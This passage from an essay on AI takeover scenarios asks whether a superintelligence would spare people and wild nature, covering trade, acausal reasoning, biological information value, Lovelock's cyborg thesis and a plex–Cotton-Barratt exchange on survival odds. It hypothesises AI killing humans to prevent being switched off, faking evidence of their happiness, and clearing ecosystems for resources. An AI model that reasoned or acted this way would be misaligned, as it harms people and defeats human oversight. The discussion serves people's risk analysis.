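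The calculation assumes that both countries continue to exist. Horses could still pull carts after cars arrived, but their work was no longer always worth the cost of their hay, and owners sent many of them to glue factories. The same problem arises with land. Suppose a hectare of forest supplies a machine with clean water worth 10 units a year, while solar panels on the same hectare would supply power worth 50. The machine would gain 40 units a year more by clearing the forest than by keeping it as a trading partner.

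Soares gives the example of cows, which people keep partly because nobody can yet rearrange a cow's atoms into something more useful. In general, greater skill makes it easier to replace a trading partner with something better. Living things would be safe only while they were the best available use of their land and materials.

People can make threats and offers, and a machine might lose more by fighting them than by bargaining with them. A forest can't resist or bargain, so trade would protect wild species only if someone else paid for their protection.

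*Why ASI Might Preserve Its Progenitors* argues that a superintelligence can't rule out meeting distant advanced civilisations, perhaps hundreds of millions of years from now. They might judge whether to trust it by how it treated the species that made it, so sparing that species would be a precaution that takes few resources. A machine might also suspect that it was in a simulation designed to test its behaviour.

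The machine's incentive to spare people depends on how it makes decisions. If it considers only the effects its actions cause, it will spare people only as long as it expects to benefit from doing so. If it reasons that similar machines elsewhere will make the same choice, it has more to gain from a policy of restraint, because it would prefer a universe in which those machines were restrained too. Greenblatt estimates a chance of about 75% that this kind of trade would provide enough incentive to keep people alive, assuming that the machine cares about such trade and nobody offers more for a different outcome.

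*Why ASI Might Preserve Its Progenitors* raises several objections to its own argument. Killing people and fabricating evidence of their happiness might take fewer resources than preserving them, and powerful machines might learn to inspect one another's minds and no longer need such evidence. When the machine dealt with other civilisations, people might matter to it as little as honey bees have usually mattered to people. The argument also covers only the machine's creators. It could extend to other animals, such as frogs, if distant observers value whole ecosystems or treat restraint towards any weaker creature as a good sign, but these are further guesses about observers who may not exist.

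### Living things as information

The same post suggests that the history of life on Earth could be valuable data, which a machine might study or trade. Evolution has tested designs for nearly four billion years, producing venoms, enzymes and ways of surviving drought that even a superintelligence might learn from. Extinction is permanent, so a machine unsure what it would later find useful would have some reason to delay destroying species. *Epistle to the Successor*, an open letter to a future superintelligence, mostly assumes a reader that neither loves nor hates people, but admits that such a reader could probably refute its arguments.

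An obvious objection is that a machine can copy information and then destroy the original. If there are 10 million species and an average genome takes up a gigabyte, one genome from each would fill 10 petabytes, a small part of a large data centre's storage. But the genomes would leave out most of what the species do to one another and to their surroundings. Learning that would require studying living communities in their natural places, probably for many years.

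Curiosity is therefore a good reason to delay destruction, but it weakens as the machine learns. The machine would learn less from the thousandth similar hectare of forest than from the first, so a few reserves might be enough. A machine that could rebuild a forest from its records would no longer treat clearing it as irreversible. If clearing the land provided more resources than storing the records used, the machine could clear the forest and still have the option of restoring it.

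### Lovelock's cyborgs

James Lovelock, an English scientist and inventor, thought that machines would need living things to stay cool. He was best known for the Gaia hypothesis, developed in the 1970s with the biologist Lynn Margulis, the idea that living things, rocks, air and oceans form a single system that keeps the Earth fit for life. In *Novacene*, published in 2019 around his hundredth birthday, he wrote that the next stage in that system's history belongs to "cyborgs", by which he meant self-made electronic beings with no flesh.

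The argument in the book runs roughly as follows:

1. The Sun has become about 20% brighter over the past 3.5 billion years, which by itself should have raised the Earth's surface to about 50°C.
2. Living things prevented this, largely by removing carbon dioxide from the air.
3. The Sun will go on getting brighter, and electronic beings are likely to be about as vulnerable to heat as people are.
4. They will therefore preserve the living world in order to keep the planet cool.

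Lovelock's best-known support for the second step is Daisyworld, a computer model of a planet with two kinds of daisy. Black daisies absorb sunlight and warm the planet, while white ones reflect it and cool the planet. As the planet's star gets hotter, the white daisies have an advantage and spread, which limits the warming. The model shows that natural selection can regulate a climate without anyone planning it. But according to *Our Cyborg Progeny* in the London Review of Books, Andrew Watson, who built the model with Lovelock, later doubted that every living planet would regulate itself. Perhaps we live on a planet that does because complex life couldn't have evolved on one that doesn't.

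The third step is the weakest, because computer chips tolerate much more heat than most animals do. *What Can We Learn from James Lovelock's latest book Novacene* reports Lovelock's warning that at 47°C the Earth would fairly quickly enter an irreversible phase and come to resemble Venus, and that the real tipping point might be much lower. But 47°C is 32 degrees above the present average, so a machine could keep the planet below Lovelock's danger point and most of the planet's ecosystems could still be lost.

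Machines might also find other ways to keep cool. In the BBC Science Focus interview *James Lovelock*, Lovelock conceded that the cyborgs could put up mirrors to reflect sunlight and might eventually move somewhere more comfortable. *Novacene* considers whether electronic light collectors could replace plants, which would reduce the oxygen in the air.

The need is not urgent either. Lovelock expected the brightening Sun to become unbearable in several hundred million years. To beings that think 10,000 times faster than people, 300 million years would feel like 3 trillion, and Lovelock told Discover, in *At 100, James Lovelock Has New Ideas About Gaia and Earth's Future*, that they might not worry about something so distant. Industrial warming threatens the machines sooner, but they could reduce it by moving their own industry or shading the planet.

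Appleyard, in *James Lovelock Looks Beyond Gaia*, describes preserving the biosphere as the best way for the machines to keep the planet cool. This is plausible for machines that had only just become independent and had no better method. Lovelock (2020), in *Gaia Will Soon Belong to the Cyborgs*, wrote that they would need the organic world "initially at least". Even if the argument works, it protects only the living things that do the cooling, so the machines would have strong reason to preserve forests and ocean algae but hardly any to preserve a rare frog. The London Review of Books finds it unclear whether the cyborgs would need people.

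### Would nature outlive humanity?

*If we go extinct due to misaligned AI, at least nature will* (plex, 2024), an article on the website aisafety.info, argues that an AI takeover would not free land and sunlight for other species as a nuclear war would, because the AI would still be there to compete for them. People who imagine a nuclear war or a climate disaster sometimes take comfort in the thought that forests would grow back over the ruined cities, but by this argument they could not expect the same after an AI takeover.

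Owen Cotton-Barratt replied that the conclusion was plausible but not clear. Many people value conservation, and it may be a fairly simple goal to give a machine, so a somewhat misaligned machine might devote a small part of its resources to nature. But such a machine would probably spare some people as well. Cotton-Barratt therefore described a middle case, in which a machine values nature but isn't strong enough to seize power reliably while people are alive. People might switch it off or build a rival, which would give it a reason to kill them but not to destroy forests. His argument that most goals concern process as well as outcomes grew out of this exchange.

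When Cotton-Barratt pressed the point, plex put the chance of nature surviving an AI takeover that killed everyone at less than 0.1%. Cotton-Barratt guessed around 1%, partly because of doubt about the reasoning on both sides, and wasn't confident that plex's figure was too small. Cotton-Barratt's estimate of nature surviving if most people died was higher, at tens of percentage points, mostly from cases where the machine kept a small number of people alive.

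The large gap between 1% and tens of percent arises because the lower figure assumes that the machine kills everyone. A machine that does so probably doesn't care about living things, or has a goal that leaves no room for them. One that leaves survivors is more likely to have some concern or use for life. Suppose there are 100 takeovers in which most people die. In 60 of them nobody survives, and nature has a 1% chance in each. In the other 40 a few people survive, and so does nature in 30. Nature's overall chance is then about 31%. Replacing Cotton-Barratt's 1% with plex's 0.1% lowers it to about 30%, so their disagreement matters far less than how often a machine would leave survivors and whether nature would survive with them.

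Greenblatt, who also commented on the article, thinks human extinction is unlikely even after a takeover, because the machines may be slightly kind or may spare people as part of a trade. Greenblatt thinks similar arguments apply to nature, to the extent that people or aliens care about it. But keeping people alive can take far fewer resources than preserving the Earth's biosphere. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so 8 billion people need 800 gigawatts, or about five millionths of the sunlight that reaches the planet. Growing their food would take more, but still a small share. In Greenblatt's notes on takeover, a machine with only a very weak motive to spare people might boil the oceans and destroy the biosphere while people lived on in a shelter. If it also gave the survivors even a tiny share of its resources to use as they wished, they could easily preserve some of the living world.
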